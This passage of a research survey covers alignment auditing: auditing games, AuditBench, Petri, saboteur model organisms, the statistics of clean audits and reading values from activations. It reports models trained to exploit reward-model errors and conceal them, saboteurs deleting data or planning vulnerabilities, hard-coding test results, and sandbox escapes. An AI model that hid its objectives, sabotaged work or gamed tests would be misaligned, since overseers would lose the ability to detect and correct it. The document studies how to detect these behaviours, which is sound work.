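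The DPO model exploited the held-out errors more often than before. The researchers also tried plain fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers without comparing them to other answers. That model exploited the trained errors more often than before, but the held-out ones less often.

They suggest that the cause was a leak in the data. They tried to remove every example in which a held-out error was relevant, but they probably missed some in which the model could have exploited such an error and didn't. Imitating these answers teaches the model not to exploit it. DPO learns only from the difference between the two answers in a pair, and if neither exploits the held-out error, that difference still favours exploiting errors in general. Whatever the cause, the two methods used the same high-scoring answers and produced models that generalised in opposite directions.

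The test with new errors was less successful. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which mentioned a preference, such as for bullet points, and then asked about a different article. They compared how often the model followed the preference when the article attributed it to a reward model and when it attributed it to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer. This difference had grown by 11 percentage points over training in the original Haiku model, but it grew only slightly in Llama, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The Llama model may therefore have learned something narrower than "please reward models", such as exploiting the kinds of error described in its documents.

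Llama also revealed less about the errors than Haiku did. When Haiku wrote the user's next message instead of its own, it revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of samples. When it continued a third-person description of "the assistant", it did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero in Llama after training against attempts to extract a confession, although that training had not used either method.

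### Auditors that can start again

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Language-model agents can start afresh every time, which makes it possible to measure a success rate. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested three agents, each on a different task:

| Agent | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
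| Investigator | Solve the game that Marks and colleagues had set for human teams | 13% of single runs; 42% when a further agent combined many runs |
| Evaluation builder | Write a test for a behaviour that a researcher names | 88% of tests told models with and without the behaviour apart |
| Red-teaming agent | Find unspecified bad behaviour through hundreds of conversations | 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

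The agent knew which behaviour to look for when it scored 88%, so that figure is not a detection rate for hidden objectives. The red-teaming result depended on people reviewing many possibly concerning conversations. On the investigator's task, which is closest to a real audit, single agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Even the 42% may be too high for an unfamiliar model, since the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent.

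### AuditBench

Success on one model organism could depend on the details of that model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 of them for *AuditBench*, again from Llama 3.3 70B, by planting 14 behaviours in four ways each. Some behaviours are easy to notice, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, or uniformly positive feedback for anyone who works at Anthropic. Not all of these are goals in the usual sense, so the benchmark is better described as a test for hidden behaviours.

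The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations with the target model, and in most conditions it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must name ten possible hidden behaviours, and another model checks whether any are correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target and each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
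| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn, or continuing raw text, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Continuing raw text, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

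The first three methods are black-box tools, which need no access to the inside of the network. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the answers together. These versions use the same underlying technique as the second row, but their success rates are 17 to 23 points higher.

The difference comes largely from how the agent used the simple versions. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation, the agent never tried the tool. When it could prefill an answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have said anyway. Scaffolding produces many varied attempts without relying on the agent's judgement. A more capable agent might need scaffolding less, so the results in the table may reflect Haiku 4.5 more than the techniques.

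White-box tools, which read or change a network's internal activity, helped on some targets but did worse than the scaffolded tools overall. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could provide good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. For example, one target secretly wrote the expected test results into its programs when a problem was impossible. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering was harmful because it often made the target admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those.

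#### How the planting changed the difficulty

Half of the target models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents that described it. The other half learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. All were then trained not to admit to the behaviour. Some were trained only to imitate answers that didn't reveal it, while others were also penalised for answers that did, using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO).

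Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and then only to imitate discreet answers. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which were trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. With scaffolded raw-text continuation, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of twelve did worse than plain chat.

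The 58% for the best tool is therefore an average over very different targets. A model trained on documents tends to reproduce something like them when it continues raw text, so this tool suits behaviours planted through such training. If the benchmark had used only document-trained models, the tool would have looked like a nearly complete solution.

AuditBench also does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model with no planted behaviour. Every target has one, and the agent must always name ten candidates, so it cannot declare a model clean. The success rates measure only how often the right answer appears on the agent's list.

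### Petri

The summaries in the table come from Petri, an automated tool. A researcher writes a seed, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation with the target model, playing the user and simulating any software tools. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception. Petri includes over 170 seeds, according to its current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

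Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) was mainly an attempt to reduce evaluation awareness. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks unrealistic. Anthropic also revised the old seeds and added 70 new ones. Together, the classifier and the revised seeds led to a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested.

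The added realism meant that opportunities to misbehave came later in a conversation, surrounded by mundane material, and some models seem to have missed them. As a result, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. A lower score in the new version can therefore mean that a model either resisted an opportunity or didn't notice it. Anthropic also cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds invite a given behaviour.

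Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the new version lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with the target's real system prompt and the software that would surround the target in use. Anthropic has also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in more depth.

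None of these changes has itself been shown to improve the detection of hidden objectives. The AuditBench figure of 30.9% is for the first version with its default seeds, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage. With Petri's summaries, the investigator found the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. In many runs, it used its few remaining questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, and missed what ordinary chat would have shown.

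#### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the internal version of Petri that Anthropic uses in its audits. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. The test also included two benign models. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 seeds, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

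He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models. The automated report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts from the other two contained clear evidence, including statements that the model intended sabotage. But the averages obscured this evidence because the benign models also misbehaved in minor ways.

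Comparing the automated scores with those of the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less, would have exposed all three saboteurs. However, the two benign models also scored worse than the released model, so the comparison could have made them look suspicious too. An audit therefore needs a matched baseline, just as a paired design does.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their model has a hidden objective. Their audit detects such objectives 40% of the time, and it raises a false alarm on 5% of innocent models. (The 40% is close to what the better automated investigators achieve on the game from 2025.) Let $h$ be the initial probability, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. If the audit finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

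$$P(\text{hidden objective} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{(1-d)\,h}{(1-d)\,h + (1-f)(1-h)} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.9} \approx 0.066$$

A clean result lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 6.6%. This is weak evidence because a model with a hidden objective would also pass 60% of the time. An alarm would raise the probability to 47%.

The next table repeats the calculation with success rates from AuditBench in place of the 40%. This makes the audit look better than it is, because AuditBench counts a success if any of ten guesses is right. The 5% false-alarm rate is still an assumption.

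| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Probability after a clean audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22.2% | Average over tools, hardest group | 8.3% |
| 35.5% | Plain chat, all targets | 7.0% |
| 58.0% | Best tool, all targets | 4.7% |
| 86.6% | Best tool, easiest group | 1.5% |

To bring the probability below 1%, the audit would need a detection rate above 91%.

Repeating an audit with the same tool helps less than running an independent one. Two clean results from independent audits would lower the probability to 4.2%, but the misses are not spread evenly over the planted behaviours. With plain chat, the AuditBench agent nearly always noticed the concern for animal welfare and rarely noticed the special treatment of Anthropic staff. If an audit misses the same objectives every time, repeating it adds almost nothing, and the effort is better spent on a different tool. Once the agent could have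 the target write user messages in bulk, the simulated users began to claim that they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the special treatment in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the targets.

The study of saboteurs is more encouraging, since the human auditor found all three and cleared both benign models. But five models are too few to estimate the rates in the formula. An auditor with a 50% detection rate would catch all three saboteurs one time in eight, and one with a 50% false-alarm rate would clear both benign models one time in four.

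### Planted and natural objectives

All these detection rates come from tests on planted flaws, and an objective that arises in ordinary training could be easier or harder to find.

There are good reasons to think that planted objectives are easier to find than natural ones. The Haiku model was trained on documents describing its own objective. Given an empty prompt, it wrote about reward-model errors in 2.4% of cases. Marks attributes this to training on those documents so late, and would expect a rate near zero if they had been part of pretraining. One of the saboteur models completed the phrase "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert vulnerabilities, and Treutlein and colleagues suspect that their training method caused this too. Narrow fine-tuning also tends to change a small part of a network that is easy to interpret, whereas a natural objective might be spread more widely.

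But researchers trained these model organisms to withstand an auditor's questions, which ordinary training does not usually do. They also chose some of the planted behaviours because these rarely appear. A goal that a model picked up from a flawed reward might affect thousands of everyday answers, giving auditors many more chances to notice it. This advantage would shrink if the model were capable enough to hide the goal without being trained to.

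The usual reply is to plant objectives in several ways and see which results stay the same. This works reasonably well for comparing tools. Scaffolded prompts helped on most types of target, while honesty steering did badly overall, and it would be a little surprising if natural objectives reversed that. The method works less well for estimating the detection rate, which already differs by a factor of more than two between AuditBench's easiest and hardest groups. The rate for natural objectives may fall outside that range.

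Auditors have also found behaviours that nobody planted. While checking AuditBench, the researchers scanned 11,060 transcripts for unintended behaviour and found that some target models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own. They traced this to a mistake in the KTO data, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer, and they retrained the models. Anthropic's red-teaming agent also found a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4. Both are visible habits rather than concealed goals, so they show only that audits can find the natural flaws that are easier to detect.

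A closer test would use models that acquired their objectives as a side effect of training. The models that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tasks are good candidates, because nobody directly rewarded their sabotage or harmful goals. Auditors who knew nothing about that training could try to identify the models' objectives and where they came from.

### Adding an audit to a reward paper

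A paper that introduces a new reward signal already involves a trained model and, ideally, a matched baseline. The developers of the appliance shop's assistant could give auditors both models under neutral names, along with the training data, since access to data mattered so much in the 2025 auditing game. They would withhold their list of rival goals from the auditors.

They would also train several copies of the assistant as controls. Some copies would learn the goal of sounding honest regardless of what they know, either from documents or from demonstrations, and would be trained not to admit it. Other copies would get a similar amount of harmless fine-tuning. The auditors would not know which copies were which. The share of planted goals the auditors found would give a detection rate for this audit on this model, and the share of harmless copies they wrongly flagged would give a false-alarm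 rate.

A handful of controls gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the auditors found 4 of 10 planted goals, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74%. With the same 10% prior and 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result would then leave a 3% to 9% probability that the new assistant has a hidden objective. The paper should report that range, because a statement that the audit found no hidden objective is consistent with either end of it.

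The auditors should also predict other behaviour with the same cause, as the teams in the original game had to do. Each prediction gives the developers another distinguishing case to try on both assistants, possibly one that their own list of rival goals did not suggest.

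## Reading values from a model's internal representations

Researchers can also look for a model's goals inside the network by searching for value representations, patterns that they take to stand for a value or trait. They search the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text). One team in the 2025 auditing game used a tool of this kind to find the documents behind the planted objective.

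Researchers can examine either the reward model or the language model trained on its scores. A pattern inside the reward model helps explain why an answer scored well, so it is evidence about the reward signal. Researchers have to examine the language model itself to learn which goal it acquired from that signal.

### Three ways to find a value representation

A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it shows the opposite. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), researchers collected altruistic and non-altruistic answers to the same questions and calculated

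$$v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left(P_i^{(\ell)} - N_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the activations at layer $\ell$ for the altruistic and the non-altruistic answer, averaged over the tokens in each answer. A second language model rated each answer for altruism from 0 to 100. The set $S$ contains only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the non-altruistic answer scored below 50.

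To read a trait, researchers measure how far a new activation $h$ points along the vector $v$, using the dot product $h \cdot v$. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the vector to the activation, giving $h + \alpha v$, as the model generates text. The vector also reflects any other difference between the two sets of answers, so if the altruistic answers are longer, $v$ partly represents length.

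With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a trait in advance. It rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

Training adjusts the matrices and the offset $b$ to reduce the reconstruction error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$. TopK sets all but the $K$ largest entries of $z$ to zero, which makes each feature more likely to have one recognisable meaning. Zhang and colleagues used 16 times as many features as there are numbers in an activation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model therefore has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. Another language model then labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

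The third approach is to compare weights or gradients. In weight steering, researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on answers that support a value and another on answers that oppose it, then subtract one set of weights from the other. The gradient method doesn't need the fine-tuned copies. It averages the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the activations, over $n$ pairs of supporting and opposing answers:

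$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_h\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x_i, y_i^{+}, y_i^{-})$$

The loss falls fastest in the opposite direction to $g$, which gives an estimate of how training on the value would shift the activations.

### Features inside a reward model

The reward model that Zhang and colleagues built, SARM, calculates its score directly from sparse-autoencoder features. They cut a language model off at its middle layer, attached the autoencoder's encoder there, and learned one weight $w_i$ for each feature:

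$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

This lets researchers trace any score to the features that produced it. For example, a feature labelled "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, and one labelled "ethical considerations" has a positive weight. The features also contribute to accuracy. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score on RewardBench 2 fell from 73.6 to 68.4.

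The feature labels are less reliable than the arithmetic. For example, the "ethical considerations" feature also responds to a stock line inviting further questions. A designer who trusts the label would conclude that the reward model favours ethical answers, but part of the feature's weight may reward a polite closing sentence.

To test whether a feature controls the score, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most closely associated with safe answers in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored a different dataset. The scores of the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while the other scores hardly changed. Part of this result is guaranteed, because changing a weight changes the score whenever its feature is active and only then. The experiment also shows that this feature is active mainly on safe answers, including in new data.

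Whether a language model trained on the edited scores would become safer, or would value safety, is a question for a paired design.

### Objectives recovered from a training run

Another approach is to work out what a reward signal encouraged by watching a model change during training. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, do this with a method called Obj-Disco. It uses the reward scores and the model's answers at successive checkpoints, without looking inside the network. The aim is to approximate the reward with a short list of objectives in plain language, such as "increase response length". The method repeats three steps:

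1. Find prompts where the current list predicts the reward badly.
2. Show a language model how the answers to these prompts changed over training, and have it propose objectives that describe the change.
3. Add the proposal that reduces the prediction error most, provided that several judge models score it consistently and that its score follows a smooth trend over training.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the recovered objectives $\hat{R}$ could reproduce the training. They trained a new model on $\hat{R}$ and compared its score under the original reward $R^*$ with that of a model trained on $R^*$ itself:

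$$\text{Model-Fit} = \frac{\text{average } R^* \text{ of the model trained on } \hat{R}}{\text{average } R^* \text{ of the model trained on } R^*}$$

Model-Fit was consistently above 90%. This is less impressive if the original model already scored well. Suppose the original model scored 0.8 and training on $R^*$ raised its score to 1.0. A new model that scored 0.9 would have a Model-Fit of 90% but only half the improvement. Even a Model-Fit of 100% would not show that the new model had learned the same goal as the one trained on $R^*$.

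A user study compared the models' behaviour more directly. Participants saw an answer from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four other answers. They chose the one from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the best alternative method and 20.6% for the untrained model. Guessing would give 25%, so the recovered objectives capture some, but far from all, of the original model's behaviour.

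The method found a flaw that nobody had planted. Chen and colleagues trained a model with an openly available reward model for helpfulness. In 58.8% of 34 trials, the recovered list included a misaligned objective, such as becoming more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. A fixed list of 15 objectives written in advance found one in 44.1% of trials, and asking a language model to propose objectives from a random sample never did. The intermediate checkpoints seem to matter, since the full method found misaligned behaviour in three of four trials, while a version that used only the first and last models found it in one of four.

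Such a list describes what the reward encouraged on the training prompts. Researchers can use it to find rival goals for a paired design, but they still have to test which of those goals the model pursues outside those prompts.

### Predicting how one value affects others

Training a model on one value can change how it acts on others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. They then tested whether value representations could predict the effects before training.

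The researchers started from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and trained a separate copy on each value. They trained one set of copies with DPO on 4,000 existing preference pairs per value, which was possible for 49 of the 66 values. They fine-tuned another set on 5,000 generated conversations per value. The tests were 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions. A language model judged how well each action fit a value, and the researchers averaged these judgements into a score from 0 to 1.

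Let $a$ be the base model's score on value $v_2$, and $a'$ the score after training on value $v_1$. The corresponding entry in the generalization matrix is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.60 on honest creative feedback, and 0.70 after training on resisting the opinion of a crowd. The score rose by 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, so the entry is 0.25. If the score had fallen to 0.45 instead, the entry would be $-0.15/0.60 = -0.25$. An earlier version of the formula divided by $1-a$ for both rises and falls, where $a$ is the score before training. It would give −6 for a fall from 0.9 to 0.3, while the new version gives −0.67.

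Training on one value also changed the others substantially. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B with DPO, the value they trained on rose by 0.33 on average, and the other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18.

To predict the matrix, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the representations of each pair of values, then compared the ranking of pairs by similarity with the ranking by $G$. The best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the matrix, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. Comparing the text of example answers gave a correlation between these two. Two values can therefore have similar descriptions even if training on one has little effect on the other.

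Even a perfect measure of this type would reach only about 0.89, because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions, but training on the first may affect the second more than training on the second affects the first.

#### What a correlation of 0.45 allows a designer to predict

Suppose a designer wants to predict in which of two pairs of values training on the first value will improve the second more. If similarity and $G$ followed a joint normal distribution, the designer would be right about 65% of the time by choosing the pair with the more similar representations. A correlation of 0.05 would lower this to 52%, and the ceiling of 0.89 would raise it to 86%.

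The predictions are more useful for deciding what to test first. Under the same assumption, about 30% of the least similar tenth of pairs would also be in the worst tenth for generalization, three times the rate in a random selection. But if the designer tested only the least similar tenth, they would miss the other 70% of the worst pairs, so the method cannot replace the tests.

If someone has already trained a model on each value, the measured matrix is a better guide. The DPO matrices for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Olmo models had a correlation of 0.93, though some of that agreement is probably because the two experiments shared training data and test scenarios. The training method made more difference than the model. The correlation between a DPO matrix and one from fine-tuning on conversations was only 0.58 to 0.69.

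#### Sets of values that fit together

Developers usually train a model on many values at once. Liu and colleagues defined the coherence of a set of values as the average cosine similarity between the values' persona vectors. They trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They then added an answer that violated the trained values to the conversation, followed by a user's request to hear more. A model was robust if it returned to its trained values instead of continuing to violate them.

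When coherence was calculated from persona vectors, more coherent sets of values tended to produce more robust models, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (p = 0.0005). Coherence calculated from written descriptions had no significant relationship with robustness. This suggests that a designer could use persona vectors to identify sets of values that may produce less robust models.

The result could have another explanation, though. Six closely related values may amount to more training on a single theme, which could make that theme harder to dislodge whether or not the values support each other. The researchers also tested only one model, and they deliberately included many sets with unusually high or low coherence, so the correlation would probably be weaker among sets picked at random.

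### Editing goals and plans in agents

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests whether editing an agent's internal representation changes where it goes. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the agent's planned moves from its activations, and then added the probes' vectors to those activations. The agent followed the edited plan instead of the short route it would normally take. As a control, the researchers used vectors of similar size from untrained probes. This is good evidence that the agent uses the representation to plan, but the edit changed the agent's route to the same boxes rather than its goal.

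*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) comes closer to editing a goal. The agent receives a target state as input and learns a representation of every state it visits. When researchers placed it near the target, it went to the closest region whose representation resembled the target's, even when the path to the target itself was shorter. They then edited the representation of one patch of the environment to match the target's. The agent was drawn to the patch, often detouring through it on its way to the real target. The goal it pursued was closer to reaching states it represents as similar to the target than to reaching the target itself. A test that measured only how often the agent reached the target could have missed this.

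A representation can also help distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. Arghal and colleagues used a probe to reconstruct a language-model agent's map of its grid from its activations, then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the reconstructed map. A move away from the real goal square may be sensible if the agent believes the square is somewhere else. However, the probe was 75% accurate before the agent wrote out its reasoning and only 60% accurate afterwards, so the reconstruction may itself be wrong.

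#### Sub-goals in a coding model

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for calling an internal state a goal. The state has to form before the action starts, allow different means to the same end, and last until the action is finished. The paper tests these conditions on Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, which had to write programs in several steps, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome and then counting something else.

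The researchers found 122 attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier in the text, whose combined output encodes the next step. They could turn this output into a correct description of the step over 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write it. When they transplanted the output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ one, the model carried out the same step in up to 96% of cases, using different code. A language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones. The transplant result is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because a memorised sequence of Python tokens would not work in C++.

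Blocking attention gave a less clear result. The model could still do most of the steps when the researchers blocked nearly all the later-layer heads except the 122 from reading the task. But it could also do most of them when they blocked the 122 instead. Performance dropped sharply only when they blocked a larger set of 250. So when removing a representation has no effect, the model may have another copy of the information.

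These sub-goals were also written in the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model keeps pursuing a step by rereading the task and comparing it with the code so far, rather than by carrying a lasting state forward. The model has no such text to reread for a goal it acquired in training, so their method may not find that goal in the same place. Models of this size also did not reliably keep to a sub-goal when something unexpected interfered.

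### From a direction to a goal

Researchers often find a direction in a language model's activations that predicts or changes a trait. There are several problems with concluding from this that the direction represents something the model values.

The best direction for reading a concept is often not the best one for changing it. Suppose one number in an activation contains a signal for truthfulness plus some noise, and a second number contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise. Steering along that direction would also push the second number, which has nothing to do with truthfulness. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between the two extremes:

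$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

$\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary among examples of the same type, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives nearly the difference of means, as in a persona vector, while a small $\lambda$ corrects for the variation. When side effects on unrelated text were held equal, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model acts on the information the probe detects.

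Successful steering is better evidence, but it doesn't show whose value the direction represents. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steered models along a direction for how good or bad something is while a text described visits to a place, then measured whether the model came to favour that place. Steering during visits by a character called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits, and the ratio between the two effects was 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. The direction changes how good a place seems, and the model appears to use it for other people's experiences as well as its own. Finding that a model represents a value is therefore poor evidence that the model holds that value.

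A direction can also predate the training that supposedly created the goal. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors from pretraining checkpoints still steered the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct model. Finding an honesty direction in a model trained with a new reward signal is therefore weak evidence of the reward's effect, because the matched baseline probably has one too.

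#### Misleading labels and failed transfers

Readers can infer more from a label than the experiments support. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction that indicates whether a model is on the right track with its task. Steering along it changes the model's stated confidence, how often it backtracks in mathematics and how much code it writes. A reader who saw only the name might think the direction represents a moral value.

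Other directions have accurate labels but are not very specific. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) gives directions that shift a model's preference between two conflicting values. The researchers steered the model on each of ten such conflicts, using the directions from the other nine. In 86% of these 90 comparisons, the mismatched direction shifted the judged preference by more than 10 points. Comparing the named direction only with a random one would have missed this, because a random direction is a much easier control to beat.

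*Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that the log-odds of a preference rise roughly linearly with steering strength when steering is weak, but that this relationship breaks down when stronger steering takes the activations out of their normal range. Behaviour under very strong steering may therefore reflect damage to the network rather than the goals the model had before steering.

Results may also fail to carry over to another model. Sadeghi and Becker translated directions between three models using a map fitted on neutral text. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance accuracy of the second model's own probe. Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 pairings, although nine pairings were inconclusive by the researchers' own criteria. Liu and colleagues found that the *similarities* between persona vectors were much the same across models, with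 an average correlation of 0.84. So even if two models organise their values similarly, the effect of an intervention on one may not reliably predict its effect on the other.

Failing to find a direction is also inconclusive. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), researchers could not extract a direction for one trait with their usual method, but recovered it by transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned model.

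#### Interventions that would support the claim

No single intervention can establish that a representation carries a model's goal, but several together can make other explanations unlikely:

| Intervention | Result that supports a goal | Result that suggests something else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steer with the named direction, and with directions for other values at equal side effects | Only the named direction changes the choice much | Other directions work about as well |
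| Transplant the representation into a different kind of task | The model pursues the same end by new means | It repeats the same phrases or habits |
| Remove the representation and any copies | The model stops pursuing the end but keeps its skills | It loses the skills as well |
| Block the usual way of reaching the end | The model finds another way, unless the representation is removed | It gives up or carries on as before |
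| Steer while the model predicts what somebody else will choose | Its own choices change more than its predictions | Both change equally |

The coding experiment provides the second kind of evidence, and some of the third, for sub-goals in a prompt. None of the language model experiments described here provides every kind of evidence for a goal learned from a reward signal.

For the appliance shop's assistant, the developers would first have to separate honesty from sounding honest. If they contrasted honest answers that admit doubt with dishonest ones that don't, the vector would mix the two. They could instead collect true and false answers to questions the assistant can answer, each in both a plain and a hedged tone, and average the difference within each tone:

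$$v_{\mathrm{honest}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(\bar{h}_{\text{true, plain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false, plain}}) + (\bar{h}_{\text{true, hedged}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false, hedged}})\Big]$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation for each set of answers. The developers would then remove this direction from both the new assistant and the matched baseline, and test them on the case where the shop wants the assistant to call a failed product safe. If only the new assistant became much less honest, the new reward signal would have made its behaviour depend more on a representation of honesty.

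This test would not rule out the third rival goal on the developers' list, which is pleasing the grader. An assistant with that goal also has to represent honesty to work out what the grader will mark highly, so removing the direction could disrupt its behaviour in the same way. To distinguish this goal from honesty, the developers could leave the direction in place and change what the assistant believes the grader rewards. If the assistant then calls the product safe while its activations still represent the statement as false, it represents honesty without pursuing it.

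## Developers' release assessments and incident investigations

Most of the studies so far used models that researchers had trained or altered for an experiment. AI companies also test models they are about to release and publish the results in system cards, which describe each model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. These assessments cover real systems, and the company's testers can inspect the weights and training records. However, the company that chose the training signal also judges the result, and it usually compares the new model with earlier releases rather than with a matched baseline.

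### What an alignment assessment contains

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the model's system card part by part. The table sorts the main parts of the card's alignment chapter by the type of evidence they provide. It does the same for OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

| Evidence about | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
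| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | Reward hacking during training, impossible tasks, pilot use, an automated behavioural audit, sandbox escapes, honesty | Staying within its authorised scope, flags on simulated coding tasks, destructive actions, harmful requests |
| Motives | Whether the model protects its goals from training, and how often it mentions a grader | Only indirectly: how much its chain of thought reveals, and how well it can control what it writes there |
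| Internal representations | White-box tests | None in the overview |

Developers' release assessments and incident investigations mostly describe behaviour. White-box tests can help measure the effect of evaluation awareness. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested. If a model behaves worse after this, some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

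The broadest behavioural test is the automated audit, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model so far and was much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it was given.

Anthropic did not rely on audit scores alone to estimate risk. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as the most aligned to date on the audit. But on 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents discovered in its cybersecurity evaluations. By the time it released Opus 5.5, Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.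 Scenarios based on past incidents are useful for checking whether a known problem has gone away, but less useful for finding a new one.

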